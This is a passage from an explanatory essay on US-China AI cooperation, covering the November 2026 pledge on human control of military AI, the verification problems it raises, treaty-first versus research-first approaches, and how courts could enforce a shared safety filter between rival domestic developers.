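In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his warning that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. Sharing test methods might eventually help them agree on what a filter should catch, but it doesn't require either side to show that it runs the tests.

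Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These standards differ, since the first covers every military decision and the second only major actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements from the talks. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

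Such a promise would be hard to verify even if its wording were precise. Inspectors could hash a weapon's software and confirm that it waits for a person to press a button, but they couldn't confirm that the person had thought about the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the rules clearly specify which decisions humans must make.

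The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27 and were discussing its agenda and participants beforehand, according to UDN's Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on those requirements would at least give a verifier something to check.

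The American and Chinese governments disagree about where any AI rules should come from. After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but in Shenzhen he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. China's foreign ministry says it wants to continue the talks with Washington but regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

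### Research first, or a treaty first?

Governments could fund the technology before they agree on how to use it. The Institute for Progress's proposal for a fully verifiable American data center takes this approach and doesn't need China's consent. A working example would show what the checks cost and how often they fail. But neither government would have much reason to trust results from the other's laboratories, so they would have to repeat each other's tests.

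Daley cites a precedent from nuclear arms control. A Group of Scientific Experts from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Scientists had done much of the technical work before the politicians were ready. Two decades is too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests that the two sides can revise as the technology changes. They could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, and measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

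The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has instead started by drafting a treaty. It would limit the size of training runs and have governments track AI chips to enforce the limit. With a draft, researchers know which claim they have to verify. The treaty is far more ambitious than A and B's filter and would require the leader to give up much more.

A treaty could also set conditions for its obligations to take effect. For example, A and B could sign a treaty that requires them to run the filter once a joint test has caught 95% of planted violations and kept leakage below an agreed limit. They would settle the standard before either side knew which results would favor it. Opponents could still demand a higher standard later, but they would have to reopen a signed text to get it.

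### Two companies in one country

Most of these problems are easier for two companies under the same government. Suppose A and B are rival developers who have each promised the regulator to run the filter. They can use chips from the same manufacturer without fearing that the manufacturer works for an enemy state. An auditor can read both companies' code under a confidentiality agreement, without showing either company the other's code. If the auditor leaks a company's secret, that company can sue.

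The government can also compel evidence. If A's hash is wrong, a court can order it to preserve the server, question its engineers under oath and punish anyone who lies. The court can do this without A's consent, whereas a state would have to agree to each step. The court can set a penalty large enough to deter cheating even when the checks are weak. If the chance of being caught is 20%, a fine of more than five times the gain from cheating is enough, provided A can pay it.

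Hidden machines are also easier to find. Investigators can demand purchase records, electricity bills and cloud contracts, and they can protect an employee who reports a secret server. A company could still rent chips abroad, where the court's orders may not apply.

But the checks then depend on a government being willing to use them against its own companies. If A's most important customer is its own country's intelligence service, the regulator may prefer not to ask why some requests avoid the filter. B could find the discrepancy in A's log and sue, but a judge might refuse to hear the case on national security grounds.
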